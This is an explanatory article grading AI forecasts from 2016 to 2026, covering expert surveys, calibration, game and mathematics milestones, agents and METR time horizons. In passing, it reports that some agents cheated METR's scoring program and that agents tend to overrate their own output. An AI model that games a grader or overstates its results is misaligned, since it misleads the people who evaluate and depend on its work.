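# AI milestones that arrived later than forecast or remain unmet, 2021 to 2026

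## How a milestone is judged late, overdue or unmet

An AI milestone is a stated achievement that someone can check, such as winning a mathematics contest, driving a taxi with nobody at the wheel or folding a shirt. Researchers, writers and company leaders have been forecasting the dates of such achievements for years, and some have come earlier than forecast and others later. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic and its model Claude proved the hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, in November 2026. AI researchers had expected a machine to take more than twenty years longer to solve a comparable problem. They had also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by the middle of 2021, but DeGeurin reported in *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026)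 that a robot built only to fold towels was still working at 68% of a human's pace in December 2026.

Both expectations come from one series of surveys. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers about a list of tasks in 2016 and asked a new sample in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023.

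### The parts of a forecast

A forecast that anyone can grade has four parts: an event, a date, a probability, and a resolution criterion, which is the rule for deciding whether the event happened. In the 2016 survey, for example, the laundry forecast was a 50% chance that a robot could fold clothes by mid-2021. To count, the robot had to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee".

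Most disputes are about the criterion. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay that grades the first two surveys, shortens the laundry item to folding "as well as the best humans", which is a harder test than the one the researchers had in front of them. The towel robot is a good example of how much hangs on wording. It worked an 18-hour shift in a French industrial laundry with, according to its maker Gobano Robotics, a 99.5% success rate. It fails the survey's test on speed alone. Had it kept up with a human, somebody would still have to rule on whether a heap of white towels is laundry, and whether a laundry worker is a fair stand-in for a shop assistant. (The mathematics item has a similar catch, since it requires a solution "without more input from humans" and the mathematician, Levent Alpöge, describes guiding Claude to the right starting point.)

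The date also needs care, because no single respondent supplied the reported year. Grace and colleagues collected around 250 estimates for each task, each consisting of three pairs of a year and a probability. They fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reaches 50%. This method can produce a date that hardly anyone believes in. If half the respondents are almost sure a task will be achieved within five years and the other half are almost sure it will take thirty, the average curve stays near 50% for the years in between, and small details of the fit determine which year is reported.

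The form of the question also affects the forecast. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half were given fixed years and estimated the probabilities. When asked when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, those who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, and those who estimated probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. A survey task that is a year or two overdue may therefore count as late only because of how the question was asked.

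### Late, overdue, not yet due, partly met

A milestone is late if it arrived after its forecast date, and unmet if it has not arrived. An unmet milestone is overdue if its forecast date has passed, and not yet due if that date is still ahead.

Each of these labels depends on which forecast is used and the day on which the milestone is judged. In December 2026, laundry folding was more than five years overdue against the 2016 survey but not yet due against the 2022 survey, whose respondents gave 2027. By Alexander's reckoning, the 50% dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved a median of three years later between the two, so grading only against the newest forecast produces fewer overdue milestones than grading against the first.

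Some milestones are only partly met. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes roughly ten predictions a year and grades them in the next edition. It grades a prediction "partial" if it pointed in the right direction but failed a specific condition, for instance because a number came close to the threshold without crossing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has scored a list of dated predictions since 2018, uses "hemming and hawing" in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) for achievements that look just like what was promised, but in which people the company never discloses do part of the work. Such an achievement doesn't meet a criterion that requires the machine to work alone.

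### Why a missed median forecast is not in itself an error

A median forecast is the year by which a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of having happened. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 50% chance happen about half the time and events they give a 90% chance happen about nine times in ten. So about half of a calibrated forecaster's milestones will miss their median dates. If none did, the forecaster would be setting the dates too late.

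Suppose that in January 2010 a forecaster lists ten unrelated milestones, such as a machine that prunes a vineyard and one that calls the lines at a tennis match. The forecaster gives each a 50% date of 2018 and a 90% date of 2025. At the end of 2018, five have arrived and five are overdue. This is the most likely result for a calibrated forecaster, but seven or more would be overdue about one time in six by chance. By the end of 2025, four of the five overdue milestones have arrived late and one is still missing, which is about the number expected from the 90% dates.

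If all five late milestones were instead still unmet at the end of 2025, the forecaster would have missed five of ten 90% dates. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about once in 600 tries, so it would be fair to conclude that the forecaster misjudged the problem. A single missed milestone is weaker evidence, but the type of date still matters. Missing a 50% date was as likely as not, whereas the forecaster gave missing a 90% date a one-in-ten chance, so people should look for a cause when that happens.

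This arithmetic treats the ten milestones as independent, but AI milestones mostly aren't. If robot hands turn out worse than expected, every task that needs them will be late, and a forecaster's single mistake can count as five misses.

Alexander graded the 2016 survey about seven years later and counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came too late. This even split is weak evidence of good calibration, because all six early milestones had a forecast date of 2026, which was still ahead, and the count left out nine other tasks with the same date that had not arrived. It is cleaner to count only the eleven tasks in Alexander's table dated 2023 or earlier. Two of them arrived in the forecast year (winning at poker and writing a school history essay), three more arrived within about a year after it, and six had not arrived. Five of the eleven were on time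 if a year's grace is allowed, which is close to the half that good calibration predicts, but only two were on time without it, which is poor. Beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds was the only task that had also run past its 90% date.

### Test score, feasibility, product and wide use

When people claim that AI "can" do something, they may mean any of four things. They may mean that a system has reached a certain score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. They may mean that it is feasible, which the AI Impacts surveys define as one of the best-resourced labs being able to build it in less than a year if it chose to, whether or not any lab would. They may mean that customers can buy it. Or they may mean that large numbers of paying customers and organisations use it regularly, in which case the forecaster has to say how many.

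In a hypothetical example, forecasters gave all four versions of a milestone, AI that tunes pianos, a 50% chance of being met by the end of 2024.

| What the forecast is about | Resolution criterion | Position in December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 95% correct on 1,000 recordings of out-of-tune strings | A model scored 96% in 2022 | Met early |
| Feasibility | A leading lab could build, within a year, a robot that tunes an upright piano unaided | A lab showed one in October 2025 after eight months' work | Late by two months at most |
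| Product | Customers can buy a robot that tunes uprights and grands | A firm has sold one since spring 2026, for uprights only | Partly met |
| Wide use | Robots do a tenth of all paid tunings in one country | They do about one in 5,000 | Overdue |

A missed feasibility date is hard to prove, because a milestone can be feasible before anyone attempts it. If eight months of work ended in October 2025, the robot was feasible by February of that year at the latest, and possibly well before, when nobody was trying to build it. The absence of a piano-tuning robot may mean that no lab could build one, or that no lab chose to. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by asking researchers when milestones would be "achieved and made public". Anyone can check that, but the answer depends on what labs choose to fund and publish as well as on what is technically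 possible.

The four also don't have to arrive in order. Weave Robotics opened preorders in July 2026 for a $7,999 home robot designed to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms, according to PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). A company can take orders for a laundry robot without showing that it folds as fast as a shop employee, if some customers will accept a slow one.

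Brooks also argues that new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economy-wide change each move at their own speed, and thinks many forecasters mistake one speed for another. In the piano example, someone who saw the 2022 test score and expected AI to be used in a tenth of all tunings two years later would have made this mistake.

### Surveys, scenarios and announced deadlines

How much a miss means also depends on who set the date. Survey medians draw on many respondents, explicit probabilities and written criteria, and no sales depend on the answers, but respondents answer quickly. Grace and colleagues estimated that their whole 2023 questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. Respondents in 2022 gave AI a 50% chance of being able to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, though Alexander and two fellow judges judged that it had reached that level in 2019. Alexander also found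 a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between which tasks the 2022 respondents expected AI to achieve soonest and which it achieved. A survey median is probably somewhat informative about a whole list of tasks, but not very informative about a single task such as playing Angry Birds.

A published scenario is a few authors' dated story of the coming years, detailed enough for readers to check step by step. Each step depends on the earlier ones. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of coming on time given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten come on time is about 11%. Steps may also come late because authors may date each one by its most likely year, which is usually earlier than the median year. A milestone expected in three years can come at most three years early, but it can come decades late, so the probability distribution has a long tail on the late side. For example, if the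 arrival time follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 that peaks at five years, the median is 8.4 years and the chance of arrival within five years is only 26%. Authors who date their steps by such peaks will see roughly three in four come late, even if all their probabilities are right.

Company leaders who announce deadlines have products to sell. They seldom attach a probability, and the date may be more a target for the staff than an estimate, as with the dates executives have announced for driverless taxis. Their deadlines still have some value, since leaders know their own plans and can spend money to meet them. But it makes sense to expect a milestone later than they announce, and Brooks's 2018 predictions give some idea of how much later. Several of them were replies to announcements by the chief executive of SpaceX. Brooks's dates were much more cautious, and some readers thought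 them pessimistic, but progress so far has been even slower than Brooks predicted.

Cases picked because they were late cannot show how often forecasts are late. That requires a complete list of forecasts, fixed before anyone knew the outcomes. The State of AI Report provides one of the few such lists. Its authors count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 predictions in its 2018 to 2025 editions, though they grade their own work and allow only twelve months for each prediction to come true. They say the misses were mostly wrong about timing and less often about direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within the year. They marked the prediction a miss in 2024, but it later came true.

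## Tasks that AI researchers expected by the mid-2020s

AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when AI would be able to do the same 32 tasks, with small edits between surveys. In 2016, the median forecast for 28 of the tasks was 2026 or earlier. The researchers were roughly right about how many tasks AI would manage in ten years, but often wrong about which ones. Some game milestones they expected AI to reach soon remain unmet, while AI matched the best entrants in a mathematics contest about 25 years earlier than they forecast.

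### The respondents and the questions

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round of the survey. In May and June 2016, the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. Each respondent saw four tasks drawn at random, so the number of people who judged each task ranged from only 24, for StarCraft, to 52.

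The second round went to about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences in the summer of 2022 and drew 738 responses, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). For the third, in October 2023, Grace and colleagues widened the pool to six publication venues, offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 responses, 15% of the working addresses. They also added seven tasks, among them wiring a house and solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem. (The survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* dates from 2019, between the first two rounds, but its researchers reworded many questions, so much of its data isn't directly comparable.)

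All three rounds asked when a task would be feasible for a leading lab, whether or not any lab would attempt it.

### Where the dates come from

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), some respondents named years and others gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For some tasks, the two groups' forecasts differ by decades, although they should have matched. Those who named years gave a median of 8.5 years for AI to beat the best Go players after training on no more games than those players have played. Those who gave probabilities put the chance at 25% within 20 years and 60% within 50, which implies a 50% chance in about 40 years, in the 2050s.

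To combine the two forms, the analysts fit a gamma curve *F* to each person's three answers by minimizing (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))², where each *t* is a number of years and each *p* is the matching probability. For Go, the average of these curves reaches 50% after 17.6 years, or in about 2034.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a respondent's three points but usually misses the third. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a respondent who gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, while the curve fitted to their answers gives it 99.98%. For the 2023 answers about human-level AI and whole occupations, using better-fitting curves hardly changed the combined forecast, but taking the median of the curves instead of the mean changed it much more.

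Alexander used only the answers of people who named years. Those 2016 dates match AI Impacts' figures except for StarCraft, which Alexander lists as 2020 instead of 2021. Alexander also counted from the start of 2016, but the researchers answered in May and June, so each date could be read as up to half a year later. The grading is also inconsistent, since Alexander's first table counts speech transcription and 3D scene reconstruction as achieved and the second counts both as unachieved.

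Small differences between dates mean little, because people seem to have chosen round numbers for tasks they thought were hard but would eventually be done. In 2016, the median among people who named years was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, from assembling LEGO to writing a hit song. In Alexander's 2022 dates, 16 of the 32 are exactly five years away.

### What was due, and what arrived

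The table covers the 25 software tasks that researchers surveyed in 2016 or 2022 expected by 2026. It leaves out three physical tasks, laundry folding, LEGO assembly and a 5 km race, which the 2016 respondents also expected by then but which need capable robot bodies as well. The first 2016 date comes from respondents who were asked to name years, and the second combines answers to both forms of the question. "Weaker form" means a system did something similar under easier conditions.

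| Task, with the wording that matters | 2016 dates | 2022 date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 / 2020 | 2027 | Met in 2019 |
| Angry Birds: beat "the best human players" on new levels | 2020 / 2019 | 2024 | Tried and failed up to 2023; probably still overdue |
| Group images into classes absent from training | mid-2020 / 2023 | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
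| StarCraft II: beat the best players half the time, "given a video of the screen" | 2021 / 2022 | 2025 | Overdue; weaker form in 2019 |
| Atari: beat novices at half the games after 20 minutes of play | 2021 / 2023 | 2027 | Overdue on the 2016 dates; weaker form in 2021 |
| Learn to sort lists longer than any in training | 2021 / 2022 | 2027 | Met in 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with web access | 2021 / 2023 | mid-2026 | Met in 2022 |
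| Phone banking as good as a human operator's, without annoying customers more | 2022 / 2024 | 2027 | Overdue on the 2016 dates; weaker form in use |
| Translate like a fluent amateur, for most popular languages | 2023 / 2024 | 2027 | Met, probably by 2024 |
| School history essay that earns high grades | 2023 / 2026 | 2025 | Met in 2023 |
| Recognise an object in real scenes after one labelled image | 2024 / 2025 | 2027 | Weaker form |
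| Go: beat the best after only as many games as they have played | mid-2024 / 2034 | 2032 | Hardly attempted; overdue on the first date only |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 / 2025 | 2027 | Met in 2020 on the 57 standard games |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 / 2024 | 2027 | Met in 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification and examples | 2026 / 2024 | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
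| Read text aloud so that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 2026 / 2025 | 2027 | Probably met |
| Translate speech in a new language, learned from subtitled films | 2026 / 2026 | 2028 | Hardly attempted |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 / 2026 | 2027 | Met in 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 / 2026 | 2032 | Met in 2022 |
| Explain a machine's game moves to a layman | 2026 / 2026 | 2031 | Met in 2022 |
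| Match a novice at a random computer game within 10 minutes | 2026 / 2028 | 2032 | Weaker form |
| Turn a short video into a realistic view from another angle | 2026 / 2028 | 2027 | Met in 2021 |
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 / 2027 | 2029 | Weaker form |
| Song that passes for a new one by a given artist | 2026 / 2027 | 2027 | Weaker form; probably feasible |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2026 / 2031 | 2027 | Weaker form; probably feasible |

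Most of the arrival dates up to 2022 are based on two gradings from 2023, one by Alexander and one in Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). They differ on one of the 32 tasks, the school essay. One of Levermore's readers had ChatGPT write an essay on the survey's own example topic, whaling and the industrial revolution. A history teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a pass but not a high grade. Levermore thought GPT-4, released weeks later, probably did meet the standard.

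The later grades need more judgement. By 2024, general language models were winning most language pairs at WMT, the main machine-translation contest, so the amateur translator's level looks comfortably met. In November 2025 an AI-generated song topped Billboard's chart of country download sales, but topping that chart takes far fewer buyers than reaching the Top 40. Music services block requests to imitate named artists, so the obstacle to the other song task may be more legal than technical. Programs have recovered equations of motion from recorded data since 2009, but the survey's version requires the machine to explore the world and run the experiments itself.

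In 2023 Levermore could not score the respondents who had given probabilities, because their first forecast date, ten years out, was mid-2026. Their median ten-year probabilities for all 32 tasks add up to about 13 expected successes. By the grades above, plus the Putnam mathematics competition, AI achieved 15, which is a good result for the list as a whole, but the mix of tasks differed from what the respondents expected. They expected success on about three of the seven tasks that consist of writing, translating, coding or answering questions, and AI achieved all seven. They also expected success on three or four of the seven game-playing tasks, but AI achieved only poker and the full set of Atari games. Levermore had already noticed in 2023 that text and coding were ahead of the forecasts and that games and robotics were behind.

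The forecasts from people who named years look worse. By the middle of 2026, nine tasks had passed the dates by which these people gave them a 90% chance of being achieved. Poker, image grouping, sorting and simple factual questions have been achieved, but Angry Birds, StarCraft, Atari in 20 minutes, phone banking and laundry folding have not been fully achieved. Calibrated forecasters would miss about one in nine, and would miss five or more only about once in 1,100 tries if the tasks were independent. Overconfidence explains part of the gap, since people who gave probabilities put phone banking at only 40% and laundry at 55% within the same ten years. Some of the five may also be feasible, but nobody has bothered to demonstrate them.

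### The games

Researchers surveyed in Grace (2017) rated Angry Birds the easiest task, with a 90% chance of success within six or ten years, depending on the form of the question. The player fires birds from a catapult at towers of blocks, and a small change of angle can bring down a different part of the tower. Each level allows only a few shots, and the survey requires levels the program hasn't seen, so it can't learn a winning shot by repetition. Entrants at an annual competition, mostly small university teams, have tried this for years, and Alexander still counted the task as unmet in 2023. No leading lab is publicly known to have entered.

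StarCraft II, a war game in which players command armies in real time and see only part of the map, got far more attention. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but this doesn't meet the survey's wording. AlphaStar received lists of the units in view and their properties from the game software, but the survey allows only the video a person would see. Its ranking also doesn't show that it could beat the world champion. DeepMind stopped playing public matches after 2019, so that step remains mostly untested. Levermore later changed an earlier assessment of this task to unmet.

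The Go task tests how much a program learns from each game. AI could already win at Go by 2016, but this task allows only as many training games as a top professional plays in a lifetime, which the survey puts at about 50,000. AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program, played 4.9 million games against itself before it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. KataGo, an open-source program designed to learn efficiently, used about 4.2 million in an early run. Both totals are more than 80 times the limit. Self-play games are easy to generate, so people who want a strong Go program have no reason to limit them, and hardly anyone has made a serious attempt under the survey's rule.

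Researchers have worked harder on learning Atari games quickly, but their usual test allows about two hours of play, while the survey allows 20 minutes. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero matched or beat a professional human tester on about half of 26 games under the two-hour limit. The survey's task only requires beating novices, and it isn't obvious whether the shorter time or the weaker opponent matters more. The survey also forbids game-specific knowledge, which rules out the easy modern approach of using a language model that has read the strategy guides.

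The random-game task, by contrast, allows training on other games. In November 2025 DeepMind showed SIMA 2, an agent that sees the screen and could follow some instructions in 3D games it had never trained on. Following an instruction to chop down a tree is much easier than playing a whole game as well as a beginner. The survey's requirement that the game be "randomly selected" also makes the task harder, because it includes fast action games as well as slow ones where a model has time to think. The task is overdue only by the forecasts of respondents who named years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance of achieving it within 20 years, by 2036, at 50%.

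### A new object and a bank's telephone

In the survey's example of one-shot recognition, a machine sees one labelled photograph of a platypus and can then spot platypuses in nature photos as well as a person would. This example no longer tests one-shot recognition, because any model trained on images from the web has seen thousands of platypuses. Given a picture of an ordinary object, current models can often find that object in other pictures. A fair test would use objects made after the model was trained, photographed in clutter, in poor light and from behind, and would have people attempt the same pictures. Without such a result, the evidence supports at most "weaker form", although the full task may well be feasible.

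Phone banking is the clearest evidence on the list that neglect is not the only reason these tasks are late, because banks have wanted it for decades and have spent heavily on it. Voice systems now handle routine requests such as ordering a replacement card. But the survey's description also includes "many one-off tasks" and requires that the service annoy customers no more than a human operator does. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had linked to a new voice bot, after staff and their union reported that calls were rising. This is only one bank, and models have improved a lot since. A proper test would randomly assign callers to a bot or a person, then compare how many problems each solved and how satisfied the callers were. To pass, a bot would have to handle both card orders and disputed payments well.

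### Unmet but feasible

Levermore graded on what labs had done and disclosed, and acknowledged that this probably understates what they could do. The difference is largest for tasks that bring labs no money and little prestige.

Angry Birds is probably the clearest case of a task that is feasible but not yet achieved. A lab could write a copy of the game's physics, let a program practise millions of shots on generated levels, and then adapt it to the real game. Labs have used the same approach on much harder games. The failures so far come from teams with a tiny fraction of a leading lab's computing power. By the survey's definition, the task has probably been feasible for years, so the 2016 respondents may have been right about it.

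People could excuse any failed forecast by saying that nobody had tried hard enough. That explanation is credible only if there is independent reason to think a well-funded attempt would succeed, and there is none for the Go task. Nobody has tried very hard at it, but the best-known programs are so far over the limit that a year's work might not be enough. StarCraft is an intermediate case. Turning video into a list of units is now a fairly ordinary vision problem, but beating the very best players half the time might take substantial work. Lack of effort explains almost none of the missed forecast for phone banking.

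### The mathematics that came early

The same respondents were far too cautious about mathematics. The Putnam competition is an annual twelve-problem, 120-point exam for North American undergraduates, and a typical entrant scores close to zero. The milestone requires an AI to match the best human entrants. In 2016, respondents who named years gave a 50% chance of this within 35 years and a 10% chance within 15 years, by 2031. The pooled median was 33.8 years, or about 2050. By 2022, the date in Alexander's table had moved up to 2027.

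In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. The questions had been public for nearly a year, so they may have been in the model's training data. In December a system from the company Axiom solved all twelve problems on the 2025 exam, some of them after the time limit. The milestone arrived around the end of 2025, about 25 years before the median forecast from 2016 and a year or two before the median forecast from 2022.

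Grace and colleagues added solving a long-unsolved mathematics problem to their survey in 2023, and the pooled median forecast was 27 years, or 2050. The machine gets a list of famous open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to "solve one without more input from humans." In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem that is clearly difficult enough. But Alpöge describes steering Claude to the right starting point, and choosing where to start can be a large part of solving a problem like this. On a strict reading, the proof meets only a weaker form of the milestone, and the unaided version is not forecast until 2050.

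All seven tasks added in 2023 have a clause of this kind, so grading them requires a record of what people told the machine while it worked. For this task, the clause makes little difference to the verdict on the forecast, because an unaided solution would still be 14 years early even if it took another ten years. It may come sooner, since the survey asks what a leading lab could do within a year if it chose to, and the machine may pick any problem on the list. A lab that has just helped to prove the hardest one could plausibly have its machine solve an easier one without human help.

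Another mathematical task requires more independence. AI must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for the top journals, and must also come up with the theorems. The pooled forecast was about 2059 in 2016 and 2045 in 2023. One famous AI proof that involved a mathematician is neither routine nor autonomous, but it makes both dates look much too late.

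## Agents that complete long tasks on their own

Most of the tasks in the researcher surveys end in a single product, such as an essay, a proof or a song. In early 2025, AI companies began making the broader promise of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through many actions of their own, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents arrived about when the companies had hoped in programming, but they were late in most other office and freelance work. As recently as July 2026, the best agent completed only about one in six real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept.

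### What the companies forecast for 2025

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and noticeably change what companies produce. *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, lists similar claims from the same months. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, said that ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world for its users, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

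Altman's prediction is too vague to grade strictly. It includes no probability beyond the word "may", and no threshold for how many agents make a workforce or how much a company's output has to change. Weil's examples are easier to check, because a user can confirm whether the agent booked a hotel room.

A year later, Newport concluded that none of this had happened. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, had become very good at multi-step programming jobs, but no company had built an equivalent for other kinds of work. His main example was ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's general-purpose agent, which spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

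That is one anecdote, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, also concluded that agents had not turned out to be reliable. He did so, however, in a review of his own predictions for 2025, in which he marked sixteen of seventeen correct. The view of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is more telling. He said that the industry had been overpredicting and that "the Decade of the Agent" was a more accurate label than the year of the agent. Marcus told Newport that the underlying language models would never deliver what the companies had promised, a much stronger claim that the 2026 test results make harder to defend.

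In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for expecting agents, by August 2025, to succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, reached a little over two hours. Progress had been somewhat faster than in earlier years, but without the very large jump that Greenblatt had thought possible.

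Other forecasts for the same year were close or too low. The research group Epoch AI reviewed predictions of test scores and other outcomes for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in AI careers. On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, their median forecast was 1.1 and the best score was 1.13, where 1 is the level of a human expert. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Some of that revenue came from chat, so it doesn't show that agents had joined the workforce, but customers were clearly finding uses for the technology faster than even these enthusiasts expected. The fairest grade for Altman's forecast at the end of 2025 is "partly met", because agents had started doing real work in programming but almost nowhere else.

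### The parts of a long task

In one freelance project, a client sends a scanned floor plan from the land registry, site photographs and a list of measurements. The agent has to produce a clean plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

The agent first has to plan the order of the work, with the floor plan before the 3D model and the model before the pictures. It then has to operate the drawing and modelling programs. It has to keep track of the work, so that when it moves a wall in the plan, it also moves the wall in the model, and so that it can still identify the current file three hours later. It has to notice errors, such as a door that opens into the bathtub, and fix them by correcting the plan and redoing everything that depends on it, since retouching the picture would leave the plan wrong. Finally, it has to judge whether the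 work is finished, meaning that this client would pay for it.

GPT-5.5 failed this project at the last stage as well as the earlier ones. It delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, made with an image generator, and a malformed 3D model that didn't match it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which describes the case, adds that agents tend to overrate their own output. The center's researchers got better results by adding a second agent that opens the files, compares them with the client's brief and sends the work back until it approves the result or the money runs out.

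In early 2025, AI agents often seemed to lack the ability to string many actions together more than the skill or knowledge for any one of them, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper by its researchers, attributes most of the progress since 2019 to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

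This helps explain why programming came first. A program with an error often crashes or fails a test within seconds, so the agent finds out and tries again. The agent gets no error message for a design mistake such as a door that opens into a bathtub.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability *pⁿ*, because it must get every step right and the probabilities multiply.

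| Success rate per step | Task of 100 steps | Task of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time looks excellent in a short demonstration, but it finishes a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting its error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that to better than one in three. This improvement of less than one percentage point per step would make a hopeless agent look promising to someone who watched only the long task.

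Recovering from errors can improve an agent's chance of completing a long task as much as avoiding them. If the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any harm, the probability that a step causes lasting damage is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), and the whole task succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step and 90% of errors repaired, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps is 36.8%, the same as for an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs nothing. With 99% of errors repaired, it is 90.5%, even though the agent still makes about ten errors. Repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong, but at twenty extra steps per error, the 36.8% falls only to about 30%. Recovery doesn't help with errors that no one can undo, such as an email sent to the wrong customer.

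The formula is useful for intuition but predicts poorly, mainly because real steps aren't independent. An agent that misreads the brief at the start will keep making mistakes that follow from that misreading for hundreds of steps. Some tasks also need a skill the agent lacks, while others are easy for it throughout. Suppose the agent never errs on half of all tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 99% per step, but it finishes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of the 37% the formula predicts, and 50% of 1,000-step tasks instead of almost none.

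METR's data look much more like this mixed case. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally gives an agent six attempts at each task. If every attempt were a fresh series of independent steps, all six would have the same result on only about 3% to 7% of these tasks, but they did on about two-thirds. So giving the same agent another try often won't help, and a customer who learns which tasks it can do may get far more reliable work from it than its average success rate suggests.

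### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a skilled person. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. When it succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person.

METR starts by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and reviewers look for runs in which an agent cheated the scoring program. METR fits a curve to the results:

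P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, and *h* and β are fitted to the data. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter than *h*, and much shorter if the curve is shallow.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as the LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The compounding formula, which assumes independent steps, puts the 80% horizon at ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 of the 50% horizon, or about a third, which would have been 44 minutes. The real gap is wider because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. The agent can't do some half-hour tasks at all, and impossible tasks make up less than a fifth of the total only when tasks are very short.

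Many employers would want a success rate above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would make the result unreliable. If GPT-5's curve held at that success rate, which nobody has checked, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute.

METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. They are nearly all software, machine-learning or cybersecurity problems, with complete instructions and a program that can score the answer. The agent doesn't need to consult colleagues or know the project's history. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, which may be much less than an experienced team member could do. Agents do worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the whole work instead of running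 automatic tests.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of 2025. Most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, and AI companies were training their models on those skills. One or two more correct answers could significantly lengthen a model's horizon.

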